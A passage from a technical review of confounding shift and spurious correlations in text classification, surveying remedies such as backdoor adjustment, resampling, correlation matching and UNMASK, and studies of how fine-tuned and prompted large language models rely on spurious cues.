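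The design also puts some of the rival methods at a disadvantage. Under Tan and colleagues' own theory, predictions should be independent of the source among documents with the same label. CORAL, MMD and DANN instead train representations to be similar at both sources regardless of the label. A perfect classifier would label 20% of training documents positive at one source and 80% at the other, so this goal conflicts with accuracy. CDANN does take the label into account and did no better than ordinary training on average, but one method is too little evidence to reject the whole approach. Veitch and colleagues had more success with a penalty calculated separately for each label.

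The validation score further handicaps these methods because it can favour settings that leave the source bias in place. For MMD, the search covered penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10 and selected about 0.1 in five of the six tasks. These five settings also shared the same learning rate, which may be why they were selected. For IRM, the selected number of steps before the full penalty applies was longer than the whole training run in four tasks. If this setting works as it does in DomainBed, the package on which the toolkit builds, the full penalty never took effect in those tasks. The poor results for these methods therefore partly reflect how weakly they were applied.

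Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only binary labels and confounders, balanced marginals and a single training correlation. Each choice keeps the rare combinations of label and confounder reasonably large. If the positive rates in the two confounder groups were 5% and 95% instead of 20% and 80%, downsampling would keep 10% of the training data instead of 40%. Downsampling had already done badly on Landeiro and Culotta's film reviews, where horror films were rare.

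The tables of remedies also give results only for the reversed test. They omit how much accuracy each remedy loses when the association stays the same, so a practitioner who expects a small shift can't tell from them whether resampling would be worth that loss.

### The missing row for backdoor adjustment

Tan and colleagues include backdoor adjustment in the package but leave it out of the main results. They explain in the appendix that the method is not meant for networks trained end to end and does worse than the others. The appendix gives the method's scores on the reversed test for five of the six tasks, using default settings. A separate check of how they composed the training batches gives scores for ordinary training, also with default settings. These make a fairer comparison than the scores for the tuned version.

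| Task | Backdoor adjustment | Ordinary, default settings | Ordinary, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Hate speech | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Death (sex) | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Entailment | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Toxicity | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Backdoor adjustment did much worse on two tasks and better on two. On death with sex as the confounder, its 0.39 would have put it fourth in the full comparison, behind the two forms of resampling and LISA. The drug abuse result is the strangest, because every other method scored at least 0.77 there. This may be because the network relied almost entirely on the source it received as an input. Averaging a confident "no" for one source with a confident "yes" for the other gives a value near 0.5, so small errors would decide the prediction.

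Despite these results, Tan and colleagues recommend backdoor adjustment and DAPPER for classifiers that prove sensitive to the shift. Their comparison has no results for DAPPER, and the evidence for backdoor adjustment, though good, comes from the earlier studies with logistic regression. In Ding's dissertation, a classifier using word indicators and backdoor adjustment had an AUPRC of 0.94 to 0.95 for drug abuse after a reversal. In the toolkit experiments, after a slightly smaller reversal, ordinarily trained BERT had an AUPRC of 0.91 and BERT with upsampling had 0.96.

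In the last two columns of the table, ordinary training averaged 0.50 on these tasks both with default settings and after 16 searches, so choosing settings on data with the training association did not improve robustness.

### Other comparisons on text

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct support for balancing. Earlier work had found that retraining the last layer on held-out data helps the worst group even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues' experiments didn't support their initial hypothesis that this benefit came from how networks fit their training examples. Retraining brought no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out data had the same group balance as the training data, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the balance was better. Their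 text experiments used BERT on the same two public collections as the toolkit, online comments and sentence pairs, but the confounder for the sentence pairs was negation words instead of genre. Their groups are cells, so the finding doesn't depend on Tan and colleagues' definition.

They also found that two methods that retrain without group labels improve results mainly through implicit balancing. One of these, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), gives more weight to held-out examples that the original network classifies poorly.

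The evidence on JTT is contradictory. The next table gives worst-group accuracy on versions of the same online comments.

| Comparison | Ordinary training | JTT |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 63.2% | 51.0% |
| *Let Samples Speak* | 57.1% | 69.3% |
| Tan and colleagues | 51% | 52% |

*Let Samples Speak* (2025) also reports a gain for JTT on the sentence pairs, from 68.1% to 72.6%, but average accuracy fell by 3.5 points. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, JTT lowered average accuracy on the comments as well, from 85.4% to 79.0%. The three comparisons use different groups and strengths of association, so their absolute scores can't be compared, but JTT's effect ranges from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 12. JTT learns from a first classifier's mistakes, so its results depend on when that classifier's training stops. If training stops late, the classifier may have memorised the rare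 documents and made few mistakes on them. Anyone who uses JTT would need to check its effect on their own data.

DFR has performed better on the comments. *UNMASK* cites a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% for DFR with human-labelled groups. In the toolkit experiments, DFR improved on ordinary training in five of the six tasks, but usually by less than downsampling, which trains the whole network on balanced data.

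*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) proposes that the effect of balancing depends on how clearly the subgroups separate in a model's internal representation, and reports supporting results across several datasets and models. This could help explain why downsampling added only 0.04 for drug abuse but 0.27 for entailment. Tan and colleagues observed gaps between sources in the representations but did not measure whether larger gaps went with larger gains.

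### Stress testing before deployment

Since neither the matched score nor the choice of checkpoint showed the weakness, Tan and colleagues recommend stress-testing a classifier before it goes into use by plotting its accuracy at many values of alpha. If accuracy falls steeply as alpha moves away from its training value, the classifier relies on the confounder. They have in mind systems that receive new labelled documents over time, where someone must decide whether to retrain.

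The plot is most useful for comparing classifiers. The classifier that recognises just the source beats the one with 75% accuracy in every cell only when the lower positive rate is below 25%, so even a modest change in how a hospital selects its notes would be enough to make the 75% classifier the better choice.

The four cell accuracies give the same lines with less work and show which documents cause the fall. In either form, the test covers only recorded confounders. Tan and colleagues therefore also advise researchers to draw the likely causal graph before they collect data, while they can still record the source and avoid sampling hospitals differently.

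## When the confounder is unrecorded, mislabelled or wrongly chosen

Most of the remedies described so far need a correct value of the confounder for every training document, which researchers often lack. Even in the Twitter data, gender was guessed from users' first names. The confounder's values can be wrong or missing, or researchers may have chosen a variable they did not need to correct for.

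### Errors in the record

To test how errors in the confounder affect backdoor adjustment, Landeiro and Culotta changed the recorded gender of some Twitter users in the training data. The classifier predicted each user's city, which was strongly associated with gender in training but only weakly in testing. With every gender correct, adjustment raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.82, but much of this gain disappeared as the error rate rose towards 45%. In their 2017 version of the experiment, the standard deviation of F1 across shifts was 0.028 with correct genders, 0.052 when 10% were wrong and 0.062 when 20% were wrong.

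The cause is attenuation bias, in which random errors in a variable weaken its observed association with other variables. If a share e of the values of a balanced binary confounder is wrong, its observed correlation with the label is the true correlation multiplied by 1 − 2e. When 20% of the values are wrong, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.48. The classifier therefore gives the confounder features too little weight. Words that indicate the true confounder keep some weight, because they still help predict the label once the recorded value is known.

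In the two-word example, the spurious word w should not affect the adjusted prediction. Ignoring the genuine cue g, the table shows how much w raises the prediction at a training bias of 0.9 when some values of Z are wrong.

| Wrong values of Z | Rise in the adjusted prediction when w occurs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.32 |

At an error rate of 50%, the record is useless, so the last row equals the omitted-variable bias without adjustment. An error rate of 5% brings back a quarter of that bias. At 20%, a text that contains w but not g gets an adjusted value of 0.51, so the classifier labels it positive, as it would after ordinary training.

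### Predicting the confounder

If the main training set lacks values of Z, a second classifier may be able to infer them from the text. Landeiro and Culotta train this classifier on a separate set of documents that have values of Z but need no class labels. Such a set can be easier to collect because, for example, some social media users state their ethnicity in their profiles.

The predicted values contain errors, so using them directly causes attenuation bias. One solution is to keep only the documents whose values were predicted with high enough confidence, but a 90% threshold left only about half of the training documents.

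Their other solution, correlation matching, keeps every document:

1. Estimate the error rate of the Z classifier by cross-validation, which tests it on documents left out of its training.
2. Predict Z for the main training set and calculate r′, the correlation between the label and the predicted values.
3. Estimate the true correlation as r′ · √(1 + V_e/V_z), where V_e is the variance of the errors and V_z the estimated variance of the true confounder.
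4. Change predicted values one at a time, as long as this brings their correlation with the label closer to the estimate.
5. Use the corrected values in backdoor adjustment.

For a balanced confounder with random errors, the formula in step 3 reduces to r′/(1 − 2e), which exactly reverses the attenuation. Step 4 is less clear. The published algorithm starts with the most confident predictions. Landeiro and Culotta say this order ensures that likely errors change first, but that would require starting with the least confident predictions.

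Step 4 can correct individual values as well as the overall correlation. Suppose 1,000 users have a true correlation of 0.8 and 20% of the predictions are wrong. The predictions contradict the association for 260 users, and 180 of these are errors. To reach the right correlation, step 4 must change 160 of these 260 predictions. Even if it chose them at random, it would correct about 111 and make about 49 wrong, reducing the errors from 200 to about 138. In the Twitter experiment, with a true correlation of 0.8, the F1 score for gender rose from 0.77 to 0.90.

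Across the true correlations tested, the corrected estimate of the correlation was off by at most about 0.1, compared with 0.4 without correction. In predicting users' city with a gender classifier whose F1 score was 0.784, adjusting for gender with the uncorrected predictions gave results close to plain logistic regression. Keeping only confident predictions helped by a few points at most. Correlation matching added 10 to 15 points under the most extreme shifts and came close to adjustment with the true genders.

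The next table gives the standard deviation of F1 across shifts as the gender classifier gets worse. Lower values mean a more robust classifier.

| F1 for predicting gender | Uncorrected predictions | Confident predictions only | Correlation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.784 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| 0.702 | 0.068 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| 0.645 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.054 |
| 0.557 | 0.072 | 0.095 | 0.124 |

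Landeiro and Culotta conclude that correlation matching is useful as long as the F1 score for the confounder is above about 0.65. Two effects of the correction may explain why it fails below that. The formula multiplies r′ by 1.7 when 20% of predictions are wrong, by 3.3 at 35% and by 10 at 45%, so any chance error in r′ grows by the same factor. A large correction also forces step 4 to reassign many users according to their label, which makes the supposed confounder partly a copy of the label. Adjusting for it then takes weight away from genuine cues.

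Results were weaker on a second task, predicting whether a Twitter user smoked, with gender again as the confounder. The best F1 score was about 0.75, compared with about 0.9 for predicting city. Correlation matching beat all other methods at a delta of 1 or more but did badly at strongly negative deltas. When there was no shift, both correlation matching and adjustment with the true genders were about 5 points worse than the other methods.

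### Why the training data cannot identify the confounder

Correlation matching requires a researcher to suspect that gender is a confounder. The two-word example shows that, without a suspected confounder, no algorithm can always find the spurious words from the texts and labels alone.

In its training data, g occurs in 70% of positive and 30% of negative texts, and w in 37% of positive and 13% of negative texts. Among texts with the same label, the two words occur independently. Now imagine a different world in which w is the genuine cue, with the same 37% and 13%. A hidden variable U takes the place of Z, and 90% of texts with U=1 and 10% of texts with U=0 are positive. The word g occurs in 75% of texts with U=1 and 25% of texts with U=0, whatever their label. It follows that g again occurs in 70% of positive and 30% of negative texts. The two worlds produce identical training data, but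 they call for opposite rules once the association between the hidden variable and the label reverses:

| Rule | Accuracy in training, both worlds | In use, if w is spurious | In use, if g is spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive if g appears | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Positive if w appears | 62% | 38% | 62% |

No amount of training data of this kind would distinguish the two worlds. The missing information has to come from another source, such as a record of Z, a proxy, data from a setting where the association differs, or knowledge of the subject. In the Canadian Parliament, "prime" and "liberals" looked equally conservative until a change of government separated them.

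### Searching for unknown confounders

Landeiro, Tran and Culotta (2019), in *Discovering and Controlling for Latent Confounds in Text Classification*, look for unrecorded confounders by comparing the training data with the data on which the classifier will be used. They use a neural topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to identify possible confounders that differ between the two datasets. They then use adversarial training to make the classifier's representation of a text uninformative about these confounders. They report better results than a leading domain adaptation method, which adapts a classifier to a new setting, and results competitive with those obtained when the confounders are known in advance.

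A difference between the two sets of texts is only indirect evidence of confounding shift. In the two-word example, w is equally common before and after the shift, so comparing how often each topic occurs would not reveal the shift. Only the combination of g and w changes, from 15% of texts to 10%. Topics can also change in frequency without confounding shift. If positive documents become more common, so do the topics that express the label, and a method that removed every topic that changed would discard genuine cues.

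*Topics to Avoid* (2019) also tries to work without a list of confounders. It identifies them with a log-odds score, which measures how much more typical a word is of one label than of the others, and represents them as probability distributions. It then uses several adversarial networks to remove this information from the text representation. In the two-word example, such a score would wrongly pick out the genuine cue g before w, because the odds ratio between word and label is 5.4 for g and 3.9 for w. The approach therefore makes sense only where a researcher has reason to think that the words most typical of a label are misleading.

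### Testing suspected cues by editing texts

*UNMASK*, from August 2026, relies on the general knowledge of large language models. It needs a labelled training set and a trained classifier, but no record of any confounder. The method has four stages:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task shouldn't depend on. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
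2. The program repairs faulty code, merges duplicates and keeps patterns whose association with a label holds in two separate parts of the data.
3. A language model edits texts to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning, and a second model checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly and by more than a set minimum, the pattern counts as exploited.
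4. The exploited patterns define groups of training documents, which a remedy such as last-layer retraining (DFR) can then use.

For natural language inference, the first stage proposed 625 patterns and the second kept 10. BERT exploited 9 of these, and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained model of the same type, exploited 6. When the two sentences shared more than two words, removing the overlap lowered the predicted probability that one follows from the other by 15 percentage points. Removing negation lowered the predicted probability of a contradiction by 8 points.

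The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10, combines words like "always" in the first sentence with words like "never" in the second. Neither model passed the test for this pattern. *UNMASK* takes this as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong association in the data. That is true in principle, but this is a poor example of it. The edits lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, well above the 3-point minimum, but the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the result may have missed significance for lack of examples.

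The groups from the fourth stage were useful for retraining. On a test set designed to catch models that rely on word overlap, the best remedy using these groups raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. On online comments, DFR with these groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% with human-labelled groups. Groups based on simple word statistics, filtered in the same way, reached 68.2%. Another remedy trains the main model alongside one that sees only the suspected patterns. With that remedy, the groups based on word statistics did better, reaching 69.3% compared with 66.0% for the fourth-stage groups.

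The editing test measures whether a classifier depends on a pattern, not whether the pattern is spurious. As a check, *UNMASK* applied the test to 13 patterns of sentiment words in film reviews, such as "excellent" and "stupid", and found that BERT exploited none of them. The paper's explanation is that these words express the label itself, but the test doesn't use that information. The edits preserve each review's opinion, so other words probably still convey it. On the online comments, a pattern that matches insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, 67 points, and counted as a spurious cue, although insults are part of what makes a comment toxic.

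The size of an effect is also uncertain, because the edits usually remove several patterns at once. *UNMASK* describes its estimates as upper limits on what each pattern contributes.

Some confounders cannot be described in a line of code, and *UNMASK* gives topic and style as examples. Its patterns for the online comments covered six of the eight demographic identities that human annotators had marked, but missed "male" and "female". Gender would be even harder to capture on Twitter, where traces of it are spread thinly over thousands of words.

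### Adjusting for a variable that leaves little trace

Adjusting for a confounder is not worthwhile if the text barely reflects it, even when it is recorded correctly. Landeiro and Culotta came across this problem when they adjusted for two confounders at once in Yelp reviews of businesses in Wisconsin and Scotland. They labelled reviews with one or two stars negative and those with four or five positive, and left out those with three. The first confounder was whether the business sold food or drink. The second was the business's location in one experiment and the reviewer's gender in the other. They varied each confounder's association with the label separately and used an adjustment strength of 1.

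With category and location, adjustment raised F1 by up to 15% relative to plain logistic regression and never lowered it by more than 2%. With category and gender, it raised F1 by up to 20% when the association with category shifted, but did slightly worse than plain regression when the association with gender shifted.

There was little to gain because the reviews were only weakly related to gender (an F1 score of 0.64 for predicting it), which kept the omitted-variable bias small, and because sentiment was easy to recognise. Landeiro and Culotta also read the reviews and found that those by men and women were very similar.

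The small loss is a side effect of the method. Landeiro and Culotta attribute it to overfitting, because the gender inputs are associated with the label in the training sample but don't help predict it in new data. Undertraining probably contributes too, because if most favourable reviews in the sample come from women, the regression can fit the labels partly from gender, with less weight on words like "delicious". For new reviews, the method averages over both genders, which removes the information from gender but leaves the sentiment words with their reduced weights.

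Landeiro and Culotta suggest two solutions, which they did not test. Researchers could use their knowledge of the subject to adjust only for variables that strongly affect the text. They could also train a classifier to predict each variable from the text and set the adjustment strength by the classifier's score. The second option is practical because it needs only the training data. But a low score can also come from a poor classifier, and a neural network may more easily detect a variable that word indicators barely reveal.

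### Many values and continuous confounders

Each added confounder multiplies the number of cells. Ten binary confounders and a binary label give 2,048 cells, so the 6,000 Twitter users would average fewer than three per cell, and subsampling would leave almost no users.

Backdoor adjustment can cope with more confounders because each one adds only a few inputs to the regression. This assumes that their effects on the log-odds simply add up. The method also needs P(z) for every combination of values, and Landeiro and Culotta offer three ways to estimate it:

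- Count how often each combination occurs, which requires enough examples of all of them.
- Treat the confounders as independent and multiply their separate probabilities.
- Combine estimates for pairs of confounders, which allows for some dependence.

If the effects are additive, an error in estimating P(z) can move documents across the 0.5 threshold, but it can't change the order in which the classifier ranks them.

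A single confounder with many values, such as the rare diagnoses that Tan and colleagues mention, also creates small cells. If there were 200 diagnoses and the rarest had only three positive notes, cutting all 400 cells to that size would leave 1,200 notes, however large the original collection. Equalising the positive rate across diagnoses, but not the number of notes per diagnosis, would keep more notes, but it still fails for a diagnosis with no positive notes. Merging rare diagnoses into one category makes the cells larger but leaves any differences within that category uncorrected.

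Dividing a continuous confounder into ranges requires the same compromise. Suppose the positive rate rises steadily from 10% at age 20 to 90% at age 80. If a researcher records only whether people are under or over 50, the rate still rises from 10% to 50% within the younger group, and words typical of 20-year-olds remain misleading. When ages are spread evenly, k equal ranges leave 1/k² of the variance in age uncorrected. Two ranges leave 25% and five leave 4%, but five ranges require ten cells instead of four.

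With logistic regression, researchers can avoid dividing age into ranges by entering it as a number and averaging the predictions over the ages in the training data, but they must choose the right shape for the effect of age. Tan and colleagues regard continuous confounders as an open problem for neural networks. They call for training objectives that can include such variables directly, and for test collections that record exposures such as pollution or smoking intensity as continuous measurements.

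## Large language models used as classifiers

A large language model can classify documents without training on labelled documents. The user writes a prompt that contains the document and a question, such as whether the patient has diabetes, and the model answers "Yes" or "No". The user can also put a few labelled examples in the prompt, or fine-tune the model on a larger set. The model can pick up an association between label and confounder in three ways.

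| Route | What serves as the training distribution | Can researchers know the positive rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | The labelled documents | Yes, if they recorded the confounder |
| Prompt examples | A handful of labelled texts | Yes, by counting |
| Pretraining | An enormous collection of text, mostly without labels for the task | Usually not |

Many studies show that a language model responds to a spurious cue, but fewer show that its accuracy falls when the cue's link to the label changes, and only the latter measures confounding shift. Suppose half of the test documents are positive, half concern men, and changing only the patient's stated gender changes the model's answer for 20% of them. If every change from "female" to "male" turns a "No" into a "Yes", then lowering the positive rate among men from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces accuracy by 0.8 × 20 = 16 points, by the four-cell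 formula. If half of the changed answers go from "No" to "Yes" and half from "Yes" to "No", accuracy stays the same. The share of changed answers therefore limits how far accuracy can fall, but it may not fall at all.

Researchers can measure a language model's accuracy in each of the four cells, and so its vulnerability to confounding shift, without knowing the positive rates in its pretraining text.

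### Fine-tuning data

Confounding shift can reduce the performance of fine-tuned language models. In Ding's experiments, reversing the association between the confounder and the label lowered the AUPRC of a fine-tuned Llama 2 model by as much as 0.31.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a newer model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. They fine-tuned it to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2. The test data had the opposite association. Each prompt also listed the topics of the review, which made the association easier to learn. The model was less accurate on the test data than one fine-tuned without the association. This measures confounding shift in an extreme case, since the training data had no low-scoring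 reviews that mentioned ambiance and no high-scoring reviews that didn't.

Inoculation prompting, a proposed remedy, adds a description of the association between the confounder and the label to every training prompt, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The test prompts leave it out. The best of six such sentences recovered most of the lost accuracy. Sentences about food or shoe size worked much worse, so the benefit did not come just from using different prompts in training and testing. Like backdoor adjustment, the method gives the model another way to account for the association during training, so the association has less effect on how the model learns to interpret the text. The researcher still has to know the confounder to write the description.

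If the data have no topic labels, a language model can supply them. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023) used GPT-3.5 for this and kept only the labels that two runs agreed on.

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, studied a case where a question's subject matter is a misleading guide to its answer. They used PrOntoQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The commonsense version agrees with ordinary knowledge, for example about which animals have six legs. An anti-sense version swaps the terms to make the statements implausible, and a third replaces the terms with meaningless strings. In all three versions, the correct answer depends only on the logic.

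Their method, causality-aware post-training (CAPT), removes the subject matter in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, guided by two or three examples, replaces the things and properties in each question with placeholders.
2. A program replaces the placeholders with randomly chosen capital letters, which cannot predict the answer.
3. The researchers fine-tune a model on the rewritten questions.
4. They rewrite the test questions in the same way before the model answers them.

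The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, after fine-tuning on commonsense questions with yes-or-no answers.

| Fine-tuning | Commonsense | Anti-sense | Meaningless strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 100 examples | 99.75% | 61.50% | 71.25% |
| CAPT, 100 examples | 89.00% | 83.75% | 88.75% |
| Ordinary, 90% of the data | 100.00% | 58.00% | 77.25% |
| CAPT, 90% of the data | 99.25% | 91.50% | 95.50% |

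As in the two-word example, more data from the same distribution did not help ordinary training when the association changed. CAPT helped a great deal. Gui and Ji state that it lowers performance on commonsense questions by at most 3%, but with 100 examples the drop was almost 11 points.

These results show that accuracy falls when the subject matter no longer reliably indicates the answer, but not how large the shift was, because Gui and Ji do not report how often plausible conclusions are correct in each version. Swapping the terms also produces unfamiliar sentences, which could itself lower accuracy. The method is hard to apply to other kinds of classification. For example, replacing "delicious" with a random letter in a restaurant review would remove the evidence for the label.

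Sentence structure can become a spurious cue too. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 statements about pairs of entities, such as Paris and France. Each type of relation, such as country or literary genre, had its own grammatical pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The test then had three parts:

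1. Ask the model to complete pairs using the pattern that went with their relation in training.
2. Ask it to complete them using the pattern of a different relation.
3. Repeat both with reworded prompts, for example with synonyms or antonyms of the main words.

With the wording used in training, accuracy was 92% to 94% when the pattern matched the relation and 40% to 51% when it did not. The mismatch reduced accuracy by 51 points for the smallest model, 41 for the middle one and 54 for the largest, so a larger model was not reliably more robust. With antonyms, which change the meaning, accuracy was still at least 90% when the pattern matched. This experiment breaks a learned association and measures the loss in accuracy, but the model had to produce a name instead of choosing a category, so the loss does not correspond to a particular change in P(Y|Z).

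In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) varied a different quantity, the share of training examples that contain a misleading cue. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on data where this share was either 10% or 90%. In one task, the cue was an irrelevant date that appeared in correct answers but not in wrong ones. Across 162 trained models, accuracy often fell at the higher share but sometimes stayed the same or rose. These mixed results provide little evidence about confounding shift, because most of the tasks involved generating text and the tests did not reverse the association between the cue and the correct answer.

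Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to base a decision on a cue. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an agent learned to associate a formatting marker with questions that called for a web search. When the marker appeared on a mathematics question, the agent searched the web instead of running code. This result concerns an agent and does not show that a text classifier would lose accuracy.

### Examples in the prompt

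A prompt with a few labelled examples is a very small training set, so associations easily arise by chance. If a confounder Z is equally common among positive and negative texts, and four of each are drawn at random, the two groups contain different numbers of texts with Z=1 in 73% of draws. The user can prevent this by choosing two examples for each combination of label and Z. Experiments would be needed to show whether the model would otherwise learn the association from so few texts.

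Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested this on older models, GPT-2 and OPT, without changing their weights:

1. Write a prompt with four labelled examples.
2. Choose one label and add a trigger to each example that has it. The trigger is a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut."
3. Add the same trigger to test texts that have the other label.
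4. Compare accuracy on these texts with accuracy on the original test data with the original prompt.

The table gives results on SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews with sentiment labels.

| Model | Original prompt and text | Word trigger reversed | Sentence trigger reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 63.3% | 12.2% | 15.2% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 90.1% | 84.3% | 68.3% |
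| OPT, 2.7 billion | 86.1% | 85.3% | 58.8% |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 93.5% | 85.0% | 69.9% |
| OPT, 13 billion | 96.0% | 75.4% | 62.3% |

Adding the trigger only to the prompt changed accuracy by at most 6.4 points, and adding it only to the test texts changed accuracy by less than 4 points. The large losses therefore came from the reversed association. This tests the second claim with a complete reversal of an artificial cue. However, the baseline is accuracy without the cue, so the table doesn't show how much the cue helps when the association holds.

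Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. Their results with the word trigger mostly support this, but their results with the sentence trigger are less consistent. For example, on product reviews, the sentence trigger lowered the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model by 59 points and that of the 13-billion-parameter version by 35.

A writing style, such as Shakespearean or biblical English, also worked as a trigger. Style is closer to a real confounder than an inserted sentence is, because it affects many words. One example with the trigger, out of eight in the prompt, was enough to cause a large loss.

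Few, if any, more recent studies seem to vary the positive rate by group among the prompt examples, as Landeiro and Culotta did in their training sets. Related work tests whether balanced examples remove a bias that the model already has. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used WinoBias, a set of sentences in which the model must decide which of two people, identified by occupation, a pronoun refers to. The prompt had three examples: one that fitted a gender stereotype, one that contradicted it, and an ambiguous one with the answer "Unknown". Llama 3 8B still showed gender bias, which was mostly stronger on ambiguous sentences than on clear ones. The model responded to a cue that the examples had not introduced, but the study did not change the link between gender and the correct answer.

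### Associations from pretraining

A model that has never trained on a task's labels cannot learn confounding associations that exist only in one labelled dataset. For example, if a research team selected notes about drug abuse more thoroughly at one hospital than at another, a model that never saw those labels could not have learned the resulting gap between the hospitals.

A large language model can learn a confounded association without training on labelled notes if the association also occurs in ordinary text. For example, articles and case reports may often mention a disease together with one gender. The model may also have been trained on the labelled data, since developers include many public datasets in their training material. Shaib and colleagues confirmed that OLMo-2-7B had trained on two labelled collections they used for testing. Outsiders usually cannot check this for models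 whose developers don't publish the training data.

Gui and Ji tested for associations from pretraining by giving the PrOntoQA questions to OpenAI models that they had not fine-tuned.

| Model and prompt | Commonsense | Anti-sense | Meaningless strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.50% | 61.25% | 78.00% |
| GPT-4o | 85.00% | 67.00% | 78.25% |
| GPT-4o, written reasoning | 86.50% | 80.25% | 80.50% |
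| GPT-4o, written reasoning and examples | 86.50% | 73.50% | 80.00% |

GPT-4o was 18 points less accurate on anti-sense questions than on commonsense questions. Accuracy fell by about 7 points when meaningless strings replaced the familiar terms (third column), and by another 11 when the familiar terms were misleading. Asking the model to write out its reasoning reduced the total gap to about 6 points, but adding examples to the prompt increased it again to 13. Gui and Ji suggest that the examples introduced spurious correlations of their own.

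On CLadder, a harder set of questions about cause and effect, GPT-4o scored about 56% in all three versions when it answered directly. That score is close to guessing and leaves little accuracy to lose, so its stability is weak evidence of robustness. These comparisons, like those of the fine-tuned models, don't measure P(Y|Z).

Gui and Ji also assume that pretraining data are so large and varied that their biases largely cancel out when a model only has to identify what a question mentions. However, they expect the model's answers to carry biases from pretraining. The size of the pretraining data alone is therefore not a reason to trust a model's classifications.

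### Gender in clinical classification

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct which of 16 diseases each hospital discharge summary in a set documented. They gave the model each note twice, once with a prompt that described the patient as male and once as female. They chose diseases for which gender should not affect the answer. Switching the stated gender changed the answer for 25.1% of the notes overall, from 9.7% for gout to 53.5% for hypertension. The notes stayed the same, so their pronouns may have contradicted one of the prompts.

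Trajectory-guided steering tries to correct such errors without knowing the confounder:

1. Run the model on the prompt and calculate, at each of its layers, how strongly it favours "Yes" over "No".
2. Find the layer where it first seems to commit to an answer, and compare its preference there with its preference at the last layer.
3. If the two layers favour different answers, leave the prediction alone. If they agree and the preference has grown by more than a threshold, strengthen it. If they agree on "Yes" but the preference has not grown enough, push towards "No". Leave all other cases alone.
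4. Generate the answer with the scores for "Yes" and "No" shifted accordingly.

The method corrected 17.7% of the wrong predictions and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong. Instructions to rely only on clinical findings introduced more errors than they corrected. The share of answers that changed with gender fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension and from 25.1% to 21.5% overall, but rose for two of the 16 diseases. The method also produced net gains with Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B.

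This study shows only that the models respond to a cue. Every note appears once with each gender, so the stated gender is unrelated to the label, as at a test bias of 0.5. Reversing the positive rates from 0.9 to 0.1 in a balanced test set could lower accuracy by 43 points if all the changed answers for hypertension went in the same direction, but would not lower it if they went equally in both directions. Sakib and colleagues already have the predictions needed to calculate accuracy for each combination of label and stated gender, which would show how much such a shift in this cue would lower accuracy. The effect of real differences between men's and women's notes would require a separate test.

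*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) comes closer to this calculation. It reports that mentions of alcohol and smoking lead language models to infer drug use, and that removing these mentions reduces false positives. With examples in the prompt, the false positive rate among notes that recorded alcohol use was 52.9% for men and 36.6% for women. If a tenth of all documents were notes on women that recorded alcohol use but no drug use, replacing them with similar notes on men would lower overall accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points. A full confounding shift would also replace notes on men that record drug use with such notes on women, so the total effect also depends on how often the model misses drug use in each gender.

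### Models with unknown training data

Shaib and colleagues also looked for an association between sentence structure and subject in finished models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Because they did not know the models' training data, they used the models' answers to decide which prompts were familiar. If a model classified a text correctly with a prompt template, they counted that combination as in-domain, and otherwise as cross-domain. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms and compared accuracy between the two groups.

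On tweets with sentiment labels, GPT-4o scored 69% in-domain and 36% cross-domain, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both. But GPT-4o's gap could arise without any spurious correlation, because the cross-domain cases are by definition those the model had just got wrong, and many would probably still be difficult after a small change of wording. Shaib and colleagues describe their results for both models as speculative because they could not confirm what the models had been trained on.

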